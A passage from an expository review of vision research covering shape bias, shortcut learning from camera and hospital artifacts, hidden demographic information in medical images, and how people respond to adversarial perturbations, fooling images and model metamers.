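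A few models now match people on the cue-conflict score, but most do not. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The table combines their results with more recent ones for other models:

| Model | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 22% |
| CLIP, large version | about 60% |
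| Vision-language models, answering questions | 53–74% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a larger relative of CLIP | 60% |
| ResNet-50, infant-like training | 90% |
| Imagen, an image generator used as a classifier | 99% |
| People | 96% |

Image networks seem to rely more on shape when they are larger or trained with language. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported that its transformer was closer to people in this respect than any earlier model. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that adding language to training shifted image networks from texture towards shape.

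Imagen's score may have a simpler cause. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, point out that Imagen shrinks every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail and much of the texture. When they blurred the test images for OpenCLIP without changing the network, its shape bias rose steadily with the amount of blur. Blurring also made its mistakes more like people's and halved the remaining gap between human–model agreement and agreement among people.

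Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) describe the infant-like training in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. They trained a ResNet-50 on images that were blurred at first, with little contrast or colour, and gradually became clearer, imitating the development of human sight from birth to age 25. The test images were sharp, so blur at test time can't explain the result. In a moderate version of the training, imitating only the development of contrast sensitivity gave a shape bias of 73 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for imitating only that of sharpness. Another version reached 70 per cent and was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs than a network with standard training, so a stronger shape bias need not reduce accuracy.

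A network with a near-human score may still not recognise shapes as people do. Lu and colleagues also used images in which the elements of a scene together form a larger shape that people recognise easily. Their most shape-biased network identified only 36 per cent of these shapes, though this was more than an ordinary ResNet-50 (9 per cent) or the vision-language models GPT-4o (15 per cent) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (21 per cent). *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes altered images that keep a rough skeleton of edges but lose their texture. A vision transformer, which should have made better use of the edges, lost more accuracy on these images than a convolutional network did.

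Vision-language models from 2025 also did worse without surface detail. In *BareBones* (2026), GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 79 per cent on detailed pictures to 49 per cent on silhouettes, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 78 to 23 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 65 to 53 per cent. For 137 of the 200 bird species in one set, none of the models recognised a single silhouette, but people might need surface detail for these pictures too, since few could name a bird species from its outline.

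Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested the newer open models Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and InternVL3.5 on seven other conflicts between cues. The one closest to shape against texture combines the coarse part of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People chose the coarse part 79.5 per cent of the time, and the four models reported in detail chose it 42 to 60 per cent of the time. Explicitly asking for the coarse part raised the rate for the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 4 only from 44 to 56.5 per cent. The researchers then trained a few extra inputs to the part that processes images, leaving the models' weights unchanged, and could steer the choice between coarse and fine, and between foreground and background, in 87 to 99 per cent of cases.

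## Camera traces and hidden information in medical images

Every photograph contains traces of the lens, the sensor and the software that produced it. Researchers call a pattern an artifact if it comes from the instrument or the processing rather than the thing depicted. Networks can learn from artifacts as readily as from real features of the subject, such as fur or feathers. This makes it harder to interpret a series of medical studies in which networks extracted correct information that experts could not see, because the information may have come from the patient, the equipment or both.

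### Colour fringes from a lens

*Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (Doersch, Gupta and Efros, 2015) describes an early case in which the artifact was unmistakable. The researchers wanted a convolutional network to learn about objects without labels. They cut two patches of 96 by 96 pixels from an ImageNet photograph and trained the network to tell which of eight positions around the first patch the second one came from. Anyone who recognises a cat's ear and a cat's mouth can solve this puzzle, so they hoped the network would learn to recognise parts of objects. To prevent it from simply matching lines or textures across the border between the patches, they left a gap of about half a patch and shifted each patch randomly by up to 7 pixels.

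These precautions were not enough. When the researchers looked up which patches the trained network treated as most similar, some of the matches showed unrelated things but came from the same place in their photographs. The cause was chromatic aberration, which occurs because a lens focuses different colours slightly differently. In some cameras this makes the green part of the image a little smaller than the red and blue parts. If green shrinks by 0.2 per cent, it is out of place by one pixel at 500 pixels from the centre, and not at all at the centre. Outlines therefore have thin fringes of green and magenta, which indicate where in the photograph a patch came from. A network that can locate both patches this way can solve the puzzle easily.

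To confirm this, Doersch and colleagues trained another network to predict a patch's position in the photograph from the patch alone. The network was not very accurate overall, but on the 10% of images where it did best, its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

They tried two remedies. The first removes the contrast between green and magenta from every pixel. If *p* is the pixel's list of red, green and blue values and *a* = (−1, 2, −1), the new colour is

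$$p'=p-\frac{p\cdot a}{a\cdot a}\,a.$$

The first remedy turns a greenish pixel of (100, 130, 100) into a neutral grey of (110, 110, 110). People hardly notice the difference in a photograph, but the network's error in predicting positions rose from 0.255 to 0.321. That is still better than guessing the centre, but the error was measured on the tenth of images where the network did best, which favours it, so the remaining advantage need not come from the colour fringes. The second remedy replaces two of the three colour channels with faint noise. After either remedy, what the network had learned still helped it locate objects in scenes, with a score of about 46 per cent, against 39.8 per cent for the same design trained from scratch.

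*Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) describes a gentler method that blurs the colours and leaves the brightness sharp. It relies on people seeing fine detail much better in brightness than in colour, which is presumably also why photographers rarely notice the fringes.

### Networks that recognised the hospital

The fringes were a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the model was meant to learn. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this one problem, and that psychologists see similar problems in animals and teachers see them in students. A shortcut doesn't have to be an artifact; the hummingbird feeder was a real object in the garden.

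In medicine, a shortcut can make a network look much better at diagnosis than it is. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2 per cent of those from NIH and 1.0 per cent of those from Indiana. Many patients at Mount Sinai were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the researchers counted images from there as pneumonia cases even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

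Medical studies usually report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model ignores the X-ray and gives every Mount Sinai patient a high score and every NIH patient a low one. If a share *p* of the pneumonia cases and a share *q* of the other images come from Mount Sinai, then

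$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac12\,(1+p-q).$$

Here *p* is about 0.91 and *q* about 0.20, which gives roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 for such a model on their test images.

A network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Knowing which hospital an image came from is no help when all the images come from the same one. On images from Indiana, the network scored 0.815, better than the 0.725 and 0.756 scored by the networks trained on a single hospital. Combining the data therefore did no visible harm to performance there, but the 0.931 figure would have misled anyone thinking of buying the system.

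To isolate the effect, the researchers put together training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5 per cent of patients overall but divided differently between the two:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
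| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals differed more, the network seemed better but did worse in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by almost 0.1 in either direction, but the pattern is consistent.

A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. But the token was not essential, because when Zech and colleagues divided the network's last layer into 49 regions, an average of 36 could each identify an NIH image with at least 95 per cent certainty. Each region depends on a large part of the image that overlaps with the others, so the count overstates how widely the evidence was spread. The researchers suspect that the network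 also used small differences in how the images were recorded, processed and compressed. The patients' average age differed too, at 63 for Mount Sinai and 47 for NIH, but age could hardly identify the hospital so reliably.

Another network identified whether portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards or its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The researchers noticed only afterwards, when they looked through the images by hand, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one of them stored its images with black and white reversed, which was easily visible.

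Some shortcuts exist in every hospital, so testing a network at another hospital would not expose them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the drain and miss patients who have not yet received one.

### Sex from photographs of the retina

The hospital was an unwelcome discovery. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, were looking for new information on purpose. A fundus photograph shows the back of the eye, including the retina, its blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers trained convolutional networks on photographs from 284,335 patients. Some came from UK Biobank, a British health study, and the rest from EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease.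 These are the results for 12,026 other UK Biobank patients:

| Trait | Measure | Networks | Without the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoker | AUC | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Age | Average error, years | 3.26 | 7.06 |
| Systolic blood pressure | Average error, mmHg | 11.35 | 14.57 |
| Body-mass index | Average error | 3.29 | 3.62 |

The AUC for predicting sex was also 0.97 on 999 EyePACS patients. Ophthalmologists had not known that a fundus photograph showed a person's sex. The other results vary considerably in strength, and the predictions of body-mass index were only slightly better than guessing the average for everyone. A network that predicted heart attacks and similar events within five years had an AUC of 0.70, close to the 0.72 of an established risk calculator, but the test group contained only 150 such events.

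The information about sex probably did not come from the camera. UK Biobank photographed its participants with one model of camera, so camera traces could not indicate sex unless staff used the camera differently for men and women. EyePACS clinics used several cameras, and the result was the same.

It has been harder to identify which features of the eye carry this information. Poplin and colleagues trained smaller networks that highlight the regions they weight most, and asked ophthalmologists to describe the highlighted areas in 100 images per trait. These areas were mainly the optic disc for sex, and the blood vessels for age, smoking and systolic blood pressure. For body-mass index, the highlighting was diffuse or followed the circular edge of the picture. Such maps show where a network found evidence but not what the evidence was, and these maps came from the smaller networks, not the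 one that achieved the results.

#### Later attempts

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated the figure of 0.97. Later results were lower. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues also used UK Biobank in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021). According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, their network had an AUC of 0.93, and its accuracy fell from 86.5 per cent to 78.6 per cent on photographs from elsewhere. It relied on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, and not mainly on the optic disc. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues reached 0.80 in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild* (2021), using 135,667 photographs from a mix of clinic patients. Sex clearly leaves some trace in the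 retina, but how much of it a network can use depends on the patients and the photographs.

Other researchers predicted sex from known clinical measurements of the eye. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* summarises their earlier work, in which a weighted sum of these measurements gave an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Women's retinas were greener and bluer than men's, their optic discs were more oval, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, object that the team tested about 40 measurements on the same data without correcting for chance findings. They add that a network need not use the measurements clinicians know.

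Delavari and colleagues therefore took their hypotheses from a network:

1. They trained networks on 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes. The best one had an AUC of 0.785 on one test set and 0.676 on another.
2. They altered photographs to make a simpler network more confident that the eye was male or female. The "male" versions gained thick vessels, a sharper optic disc and a dark ring around it.
3. They turned these impressions into 14 measurements and compared men and women in 100 new photographs. Nine of the measurements differed.
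4. They tested these nine again on another 400 photographs, this time correcting for the number of tests.

Five differences survived. Men had a darker area around the optic disc, and their vessels had more branches, more branching points, a greater total length and denser coverage in one quarter of the retina. An ophthalmologist could point to all five, but they are small. The largest, in the number of branching points, was 0.3 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen man would have more of them than a randomly chosen woman about 58 per cent of the time. Together the five would give an AUC of only about 0.65 even if they were independent, which they can't be because three of them describe the same network of vessels. Most of what Poplin's networks used is still unidentified. The statistical evidence isn't overwhelming either, because the corrected probabilities of a chance result were between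 1.4 and 4.8 per cent and the tests treated two eyes of one patient as separate cases.

People could nevertheless be taught to use the features. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, by Delavari and colleagues, reports that 26 ophthalmologists at first did no better than chance or than 31 people without medical expertise, but improved by 2.63 standard deviations after training on the new features. That gain is very large relative to the differences between participants, though it doesn't show how close the ophthalmologists came to the networks. The group has since studied a question of more medical interest. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) looked for differences in how this diabetic eye disease appears in men and women. They matched the two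 groups for age, ethnicity and severity so that a network could not use those instead.

### Race from X-rays

Retinal images offer fairly encouraging evidence that such features are meaningful, because the camera is an unlikely source of the information and some of the features turned out to be anatomical. With X-rays, researchers have found it much harder to distinguish information about the patient from traces of the equipment.

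Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). They treat race as a social and legal category, not as a measure of genetic ancestry. The networks reached AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 for Black patients on three large collections of chest X-rays, and 0.96 to 0.98 on a collection from a different hospital, although radiologists generally believed that X-rays do not show race. Networks also distinguished Black from White patients on CT scans of the chest (up to 0.96), X-rays of the neck (about 0.92) and mammograms (0.81).

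The researchers then tested whether something already known to differ between the groups could explain this. They first tried to predict race from these other factors without the image:

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnosed diseases | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |

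A weak prediction from body-mass index does not rule out body build, because a single number describes a body far less fully than an X-ray does. Comparisons within groups are more convincing. The networks still had AUCs of 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with a similar body-mass index, and about 0.94 among patients with no abnormal finding. Bone density was another possible explanation, since it differs on average between Black and White Americans and bone is bright on an X-ray. When the researchers cut off the brightest values, the AUC stayed around 0.95, though they acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible. After training on a set with an equal distribution of diseases, however, the AUC was only 0.75. This may be because balancing a collection usually means discarding images, which leaves a smaller training set, but disease could also play a larger part than the other tests suggest.

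#### What was left in damaged images

Gichoya and colleagues also degraded the images to find out where the information was:

- **Fine detail only.** The networks still did well after the researchers had removed so much coarse structure that the radiologists on the team could not tell the image was an X-ray.
- **Coarse structure only.** Performance dropped markedly only when the image was already very blurred.
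- **Low resolution.** The AUC was above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels or more, and still better than chance at 4 by 4.
- **Small pieces.** In most cases, one ninth of the image was almost as good as the whole.
- **Parts of the body.** Networks did better with everything except the lungs than with the lungs alone, but worse with either than with the full image.

The researchers could not isolate any feature that was responsible, and they conclude that removing the information would probably be impossible. But an image of 4 by 4 pixels has only sixteen brightness values, so whatever it reveals about race must be something like overall shape or the distribution of brightness, not a fine anatomical detail. A 2023 study by Burns and colleagues also suggests this. It predicted race from a count of how many pixels had each level of grey, without using their positions. Body composition could affect such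 a count, but so could the exposure and the software that adjusts the contrast.

### Patient or equipment

Gichoya and colleagues also considered whether the imaging equipment could explain the result. Networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital still recognised race. In two of the three chest X-ray collections, all patients had gone through the same locations and procedures, "presumably independently of race". The researchers therefore thought local differences in imaging were an unlikely explanation.

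That presumption is open to doubt, because staff choose how to take an X-ray according to the patient. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* explains that patients who can walk usually stand with the beam entering from behind. For immobile or critically ill patients, the beam usually enters from the front, which makes the heart look larger and the image less sharp. If two groups differ in how ill they are on arrival or in which department treats them, the view contains information about a patient's group even when every machine is the same.

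Sutariya and Petersen (2026) report in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* that Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that recording settings such as the view contribute strongly to a network's ability to detect race. At least part of the information networks use to detect race therefore comes from how the X-rays were taken. Lotter also found that correcting for these settings made networks less likely to overlook disease in underserved groups.

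The view alone can't explain the AUC of 0.97. The formula for the two hospitals applies here too. If the beam entered from the front in 60 per cent of one group's images and 40 per cent of the other's, knowing the view would give an AUC of 0.60. To reach 0.97, the two shares would have to differ by 94 percentage points. A network could do better by combining many weak traces, but nobody has yet accounted for the whole figure this way.

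*An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks could tell Black from White patients very accurately from a single magnetic resonance image of the heart. The same networks responded most strongly both to fat under the skin, which is a feature of the patient, and to image artifacts, which come from the scan. Neither has much to do with the heart, the organ the doctors wanted to examine. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the image and fell when they cropped tightly around it.

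#### Whether diagnostic networks use it

Even if a network can be trained to recognise race, it may not use race when it learns to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability", but their experiments did not test this. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Glocker and colleagues, who found that networks trained to diagnose disease contained about as much information about race as a network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which suggests that the diagnostic networks made little or no use of race as a shortcut. However, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a large general-purpose model for chest X-rays contained much more information about race than radiologists could extract, and that it missed disease more often in Black and female patients than radiologists did.

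Sutariya and Petersen tested whether simple changes to the images would help. They used only frontal X-rays, with one image per patient, and trained a network on eleven disease labels. They then froze the network and trained a small classifier to predict race from its internal numbers. The classifier's AUC was 0.639, far below Gichoya's figures, but Gichoya's networks were trained to detect race from the start, so the gap does not measure the effect of leaving out side views.

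Cropping the X-rays to a box around the lungs did not change the AUC for race on images from the same hospital. On images from another hospital, it lowered the AUC for race from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for diagnosis hardly changed (0.742 and 0.738). Blacking out everything except the lungs lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.566, but it also lowered the AUC for diagnosis, to 0.696. The researchers recommend cropping, but the evidence for it is weak because the race classifier was trained only on images from the first hospital. Its lower AUC at the second hospital may mean that the classifier transferred poorly, rather than that the network held less information about race.

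Removing a known equipment trace can help a network generalize. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network trained to detect pneumonia without relying on the view from which the X-ray was taken. It made better predictions than a standard network at hospitals outside its training data.

### Fragile patterns in medical images

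None of these studies shows whether the hidden information is also fragile in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) applied the relabelling method, with random labels and a budget of 4/255, to five collections of small medical images. The new network's accuracy on ordinary test images was 59.2 per cent for PathMNIST (tissue samples, where guessing gives 11 per cent) and 81.6 per cent for PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50 per cent). These figures are averages over the classes, so a network cannot raise them by favouring a common class.

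The researchers attribute the results to non-robust features alone. That goes a little too far, because random labels let visible features leak into the perturbations, as Goh showed for CIFAR-10. The researchers did not report the stricter test, in which a fixed rule assigns the labels. Still, leakage would have to be much stronger than in Goh's experiment to explain a score of 59 per cent.

They also compared standard and robust models on ordinary test images and on images with added noise, blur, changed contrast, compression and similar damage. The figures are percentages correct, again averaged over the classes:

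| Images | Standard, ordinary | Robust, ordinary | Standard, damaged | Robust, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST (tissue samples) | 88.6 | 76.1 | 24.9 | 45.8 |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 82.9 | 72.6 | 27.7 | 60.9 |

Robust models were less accurate than standard models on ordinary images but did better on damaged ones in four of the five collections, all except PneumoniaMNIST. A hospital choosing between the two would need to know how much its images will vary. This experiment is only a limited guide to that choice because the images were 32 by 32 pixels, far smaller than those a radiologist uses, and the damage was artificial. The researchers did not test images from a new hospital or scanner, and they did not train the standard models on damaged images, which might have narrowed the gap.

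The drop on damaged images also doesn't show whether the fragile patterns came from the tissue or the microscope, because blur and compression would erase faint traces of either. To separate the two, researchers would have to photograph the same samples on different equipment and check which patterns remained.

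## Whether people can perceive what the networks respond to

People may react to a perturbation even when they cannot say what it changed. Researchers have tested this by altering pictures and counting people's answers, much as they do with networks. People could be sensitive to a pattern, so that their answers change when it is present. They could share it with the network, so that it pushes both towards the same answer. Or they could use it to recognise ordinary things. For example, someone may see that one photograph of a dog is grainier than another without finding it more catlike. Even someone who does find it slightly more catlike may never need the grain to recognise a cat.

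### Photographs shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed perturbations that might fool people. They attacked ten convolutional networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system too. They also blurred the networks' input towards the edges to imitate human peripheral vision. Their 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of noise patterns, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The perturbations changed pixels by up to 32 brightness steps out of 255, which is four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 and enough for people to notice.

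Any visible noise might make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers also showed participants pictures with the perturbation upside down. The upside-down perturbation changed fewer than 1.5 per cent of two test networks' answers. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. With cats and dogs, 22 of the 35 participants showed this increase in mistakes.

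In another version, neither label was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed by 40 steps towards "dog", and be asked to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted label more than half the time, and also did so when the choice was between "spider" and "snake" or between "broccoli" and "cabbage". This is better evidence that people share something with the networks, since noise that only hid the aeroplane would not favour either label.

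Elsayed and colleagues thought that people with unlimited time would generally still see the original object. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to label the pictures of cats and dogs, the participants mislabelled 13.5 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent when the perturbation was upside down. Part of the effect may therefore come from large changes covering up details that people need.

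### Smaller changes and no time limit

To study smaller perturbations, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of one photograph side by side, without a time limit, and asked which looked more like a cat, for example, instead of asking them to name the object. Guessing would again give 50 per cent. The perturbations ranged from 2 to 16 brightness steps, and each of the three main experiments had about 390 participants.

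In the most convincing of these experiments, the researchers made two altered versions of a photograph (of an omelette, say), one shifted towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They asked participants to pick the more catlike version in some blocks of trials and the more trucklike one in others. A participant who always picked the sharper or more distorted picture would score 50 per cent. Averaged over all sizes of alteration, people chose the version that the networks favoured 55 to 57 per cent of the time.

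At 2 steps the figure was only 52 per cent, compared with 85.3 per cent for a network that was not used to make the perturbations. If people guessed whenever they didn't notice a relevant difference, they noticed one in about 4 of every 100 trials. On the same assumption, the network detected one in about 71 of every 100. The human effect is still statistically reliable because so many people took part. Redgrave and Czajka's participants spotted most altered photographs only at 4 steps or more, so a change may bias people's choices even when it is too small for them to spot reliably. However, the two studies used different pictures, and differences are easier to see when pictures are side by side.

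These perturbations were also unusual because the researchers had designed them to fool six networks at once and to survive rotation, shifting and shrinking. Perturbations like Nakkiran's, which fool one network and hardly any others, would probably affect people even less.

People seem to have responded partly to faint outlines. In a further experiment, 396 people compared a perturbation from convolutional networks with one from transformers, both aimed at the same class and 16 steps in size. They found the transformers' version more like the target 60 to 63 per cent of the time. The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to choose the version with more edges, although the correlation was weak (0.16).

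When participants had to name the object in a single picture, they made relatively few mistakes even at 16 steps. People therefore seem to be sensitive to some of these patterns, and to be influenced in the same direction as the networks, without using the patterns to decide what a picture shows.

### Fooling images

A fooling image shows no recognisable object, yet a network labels it with great confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune made the best-known examples in 2015 with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to images and keeps the versions that the network labels most confidently. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) distinguishes two main types. Images that the algorithm encodes directly, pixel by pixel, look like television static, while those it encodes indirectly have regular shapes that often repeat.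 One of the indirectly encoded images consists of crossing red lines, and the network labelled it a baseball, perhaps because real baseballs have red stitching.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that a machine had labelled such images and asked them to guess its answers. They also tried other kinds of adversarial image. The last two columns, which Dujmović and colleagues calculated, give the average percentage of images on which a participant agreed with the network, and the percentage expected from guessing:

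| Images and answer options | Participants | Beat chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned, network's label or a random one | 185 | 98% | 74.2 | 50 |
| Patterned, network's first or second choice | 181 | 91% | 61.6 | 50 |
| Patterned, 48 labels | 161 | 88% | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Patterned, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 174 | 90% | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Static, match one of 8 images to a label | 167 | 81% | 29.0 | 12.5 |
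| Altered digits, 9 other digits | 164 | 89% | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, 2 labels | 195 | 87% | 73.5 | 50 |
| Objects with a misleading surface, 2 labels | 368 | 83% | 59.6 | 50 |

The share of participants who beat chance makes the agreement look stronger than it was. With 48 labels and 48 images, guessing gives one match on average, so anyone with two or more matches had beaten chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of those with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that this method would count about 45 per cent of blindfolded participants as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels agreed with the network on even half the images.

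#### How the images and options affect agreement

Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were spotting one obvious feature and ruling out the labels that did not fit it. They took ten of the patterned images and offered four labels for each, so guessing would match the network's label 25 per cent of the time. When the three wrong labels were random, 100 participants agreed with the network 49.8 per cent of the time. Another 100 participants chose among labels that all fitted the visible pattern. For example, a glowing orange curve that the network called "volcano" could also be a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. Agreement in this group fell to 28.5 per cent.

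The researchers had picked these rival labels by eye to suit the images, which makes low agreement likely. But the network also had these labels to choose from, along with hundreds of others, and was still more than 99 per cent confident in its choice, so whatever made it confident was not enough to decide the label for people.

Agreement also depended on which image represented a class. Nguyen's team had evolved five images for "penguin", for instance. Participants agreed with the network well above chance on the images that other people had judged most like their class, but less often than chance on those judged least like it, even though the network was equally confident about both.

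People found static-like images even harder to interpret. Dujmović and colleagues made new ones for AlexNet and ResNet-18 and asked people which of three images best matched a label. People did no better than chance, and no image was a reliable exception. Another experiment used patterned images that nearly all of ten networks labeled the same way. When the alternative labels also fit the image, people agreed with the networks slightly less often than expected by chance. Patterns that transfer well between networks can therefore fail to transfer to people.

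In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that people truly recognised most of these images. They compared the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. A network that must always pick a label cannot make that distinction. Zhou and Firestone also doubted that people would see a gibbon in the famous altered panda, but they attributed this to the limits of the eye rather than the way people identify objects. Dujmović and colleagues replied that eyesight can't explain the results for the fooling images, because the same algorithm produced some images that people could match and others that they couldn't.

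People may be able to learn such patterns, as ophthalmologists learned to tell sex from retinal photographs. Zhou and Firestone found that participants became more accurate over the eight trials with static. But all eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so participants could also have improved by ruling out images they had already used.

### Images that a network treats as the same

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) rebuilt natural images from a network's internal numbers, as Ilyas and colleagues had, but they started from random noise and adjusted it until its numbers at one chosen stage matched the original image's. They call the result a model metamer. Since each later stage depends only on the stage before it, the network gives the metamer the same label as the original.

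Participants saw a natural image or a metamer, then a noise pattern, and chose among 16 categories, so chance accuracy was 6.25 per cent. The researchers tested ten image networks in two experiments, with 22 and 21 participants. People could usually recognise metamers that matched an early stage, but their accuracy fell nearly to chance for those that matched the last stages. Many of these late metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained on restyled images to rely less on texture. Two networks that recognise spoken words also gave similar results, and their late metamers sounded like noise to 20 listeners.

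Adversarial examples show that a network responds to things people overlook, and metamers show that it also ignores differences people find enormous. The metamer kept all the information available to the network's late stage, but people could not name the object from it. That is strong evidence that people do not recognise objects from the same set of features. People might still use some of those features, because a metamer also contains conspicuous noise that the network ignores but people may be unable to ignore.

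Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, but training with random noise of the same size did not. People still found metamers from late layers harder to recognise than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's robustness and how recognisable its metamers were.

How well other networks recognised a model's metamers was a good predictor of how well people recognised them. Much of the mismatch between people and networks therefore seems to come from quirks of individual networks rather than from a kind of machine vision they all share.

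### Small changes that do alter what people see

If robust models share more features with people, perturbations made for them should affect people more than those made for ordinary models. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds each. The participants chose from nine categories, such as "dog", "crab" and "insect", so guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time.

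The total change was at most 30, on a scale where two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. Spread evenly, 30 is about 20 brightness steps per colour value, well above the limit in most tests of networks. People cope easily with random noise of this size, and perturbations made for a standard ResNet-50 hardly changed their answers. But when the researchers used a robust ResNet-50 to make the perturbations, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Perturbations towards a chosen category led people to report it 60 per cent of the time. Blending in part of a real photograph from that category, within the same limit, had no such effect.

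Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the result did not depend on haste. The changes had to be roughly twice as large to mislead people as often as they misled a second robust network. Gaziv and colleagues call these changes "wormholes" between categories that seem far apart.

It's debatable whether the participants were wrong. If a perturbation adds a crab's legs and claws to a picture of a dog, "crab" may be a fair description of the new picture. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people identify objects using some of the same features as a robust model, but it doesn't show that people have a hidden sensitivity to the fragile features of standard models.

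Changes within the usual size limit can have a similar effect. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes changes of at most 8/255 that made both a model and human observers see a house as a road and a sea as a mountain. Bartoldson and colleagues had found the same problem among the images that fooled their best network.

### Pictures on the border between two answers

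A network can share some features with people and still draw the line between categories in a different place. Reznik and colleagues had ten people judge each of 1,008 images designed to make four robust classifiers disagree. The classifiers matched individual answers 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched individual answers 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time.

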